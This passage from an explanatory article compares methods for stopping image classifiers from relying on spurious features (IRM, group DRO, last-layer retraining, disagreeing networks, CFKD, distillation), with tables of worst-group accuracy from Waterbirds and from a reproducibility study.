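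The choice of environments matters as well. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another coloured version of the digits, in which each label had two colours. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either of two ways of dividing the images into environments, although a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly. If the labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label in every environment, so IRM would not penalise relying on it.

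### Models that must disagree

Another approach trains two or more networks to fit the same labelled images while giving different answers on unlabelled ones. For two networks and two labels, the extra term in the loss can be

−log( p₁(star) · p₂(moon) + p₁(moon) · p₂(star) )

averaged over the unlabelled images, where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The term is small when one network confidently answers "star" and the other "moon".

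Suppose the unlabelled images show stars and moons in random positions, and the first network classifies by position. The second must still fit the training images, so it can disagree with the first only on images that show a shape in an unfamiliar position. If the first network predicts "moon" for a star in the top left, the second has to predict "star". Classifying by shape would produce this disagreement on every image where shape and position conflict, but so would counting pixels. Someone then has to choose between the networks, and a few labelled stars in the top left would be enough to do so.

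The approach needs unlabelled images that contain the combinations missing from the training data. Yunis's repeated retraining did not need such images because it blocked the patterns that earlier networks had used, but the later networks were less accurate on ordinary test images. A network forced to differ from earlier ones may also still learn a rule other than the intended one.

### Results when exceptions are scarce

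The methods differ most in what people have to supply to use them. The Waterbirds figures come from several papers with slightly different baselines, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Method | Extra information | Can it work without exceptions in the training set? | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | no | 71–75% |
| Repainted backgrounds, then group DRO | outline of the bird, group labels | yes, the new images supply them | 92.5% |
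| Group DRO | group labels for all training images | no | 91.4% |
| Training twice | group labels for validation images | no | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | a small balanced set | yes, if that set comes from elsewhere | 92.9% |
| IRM | environments with different correlations | no | – |
| Models that disagree | unlabelled conflicting images, a way to choose | yes | – |

Scores above 90% on Waterbirds depend on having enough examples from the rare groups. The reproducibility study made the problem harder. It trained networks from random weights, and in most of its datasets the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of 800 training images, which left 8 images in each rare group.

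The study also tested three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. Projection estimates the direction in the network's internal features that indicates the spurious feature and removes it. A sensitivity penalty trains the network not to respond to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, edits each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its old label. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with correct group labels for every method that needs them:

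| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
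| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

No method was reliable. CFKD did best most often, but in a variant of the tissue task with only one minority group, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. A network trained on balanced data served as its teacher in place of a human expert, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop CFKD.

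The comparison put the two older methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO, at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. The network usually classified all of these images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The researchers also applied group DRO to networks that had finished ordinary training, although it is usually used from the start to prevent networks from learning the shortcut. Last-layer retraining did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of 8. Its weak results elsewhere therefore do not contradict the earlier finding that networks often learn the core feature.

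The groups were also hard to identify. The researchers tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network, but this worked well only for the squares. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images placed in one minority group belonged there, and with the inferred labels, the sensitivity penalty's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%.

### When there are no exceptions

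When the correlation is perfect, as in the star-and-moon data, no method can determine from the training set alone which feature is intended, because the same labelled images could be used for a shape task or a position task. On images where shape and position conflict, every answer is right for one task and wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. For example, a network that scores 95% when graded by shape scores 5% by position.

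When shape and position always agree in the training data, group DRO has no conflicting group to protect, and training twice finds no exceptions among the first network's errors. IRM cannot separate the two features because both are equally stable. A method can still favour shape, as the convolutional network with averaging does by favouring rules that ignore position. But that preference comes from the designer, and it would be wrong if position were the intended feature.

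Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) show in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that an extra input can determine which of two functions a network learns when both fit the training data. They trained a network on inputs x between 0 and 1, with labels from the function 1.5x⁵ + 2x plus some noise. In that range, 1.5x⁴ + 2x gives nearly the same values. They gave the network either x⁵ or x⁴ as an additional input and tested it between 1 and 2, where the two functions differ widely. With x⁵, its typical error was 0.24 against the first function and 9.1 against the second. With x⁴, the errors were 9.1 and 0.26, although the training labels still came from the first function. For photographs, their method gives the network a rough prediction made from the main object alone, which requires knowing that the object matters more than the background.

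The information can also come from another network. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) trained small networks to imitate large ones that could recognise five kinds of wading bird. Every training photograph had a digit in one corner that matched the species, while the test digits were random. One small network learned only to reproduce its teacher's answers and scored 45.6%, because the digit also predicted those answers on the training images. Another also had to match the relevant parts of the teacher's internal features, and it scored 86.4%. With a transformer as the teacher, the two scores were 24.0% and 58.3%, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers chose the settings using images with random digits, so these results still relied on some data without the correlation.
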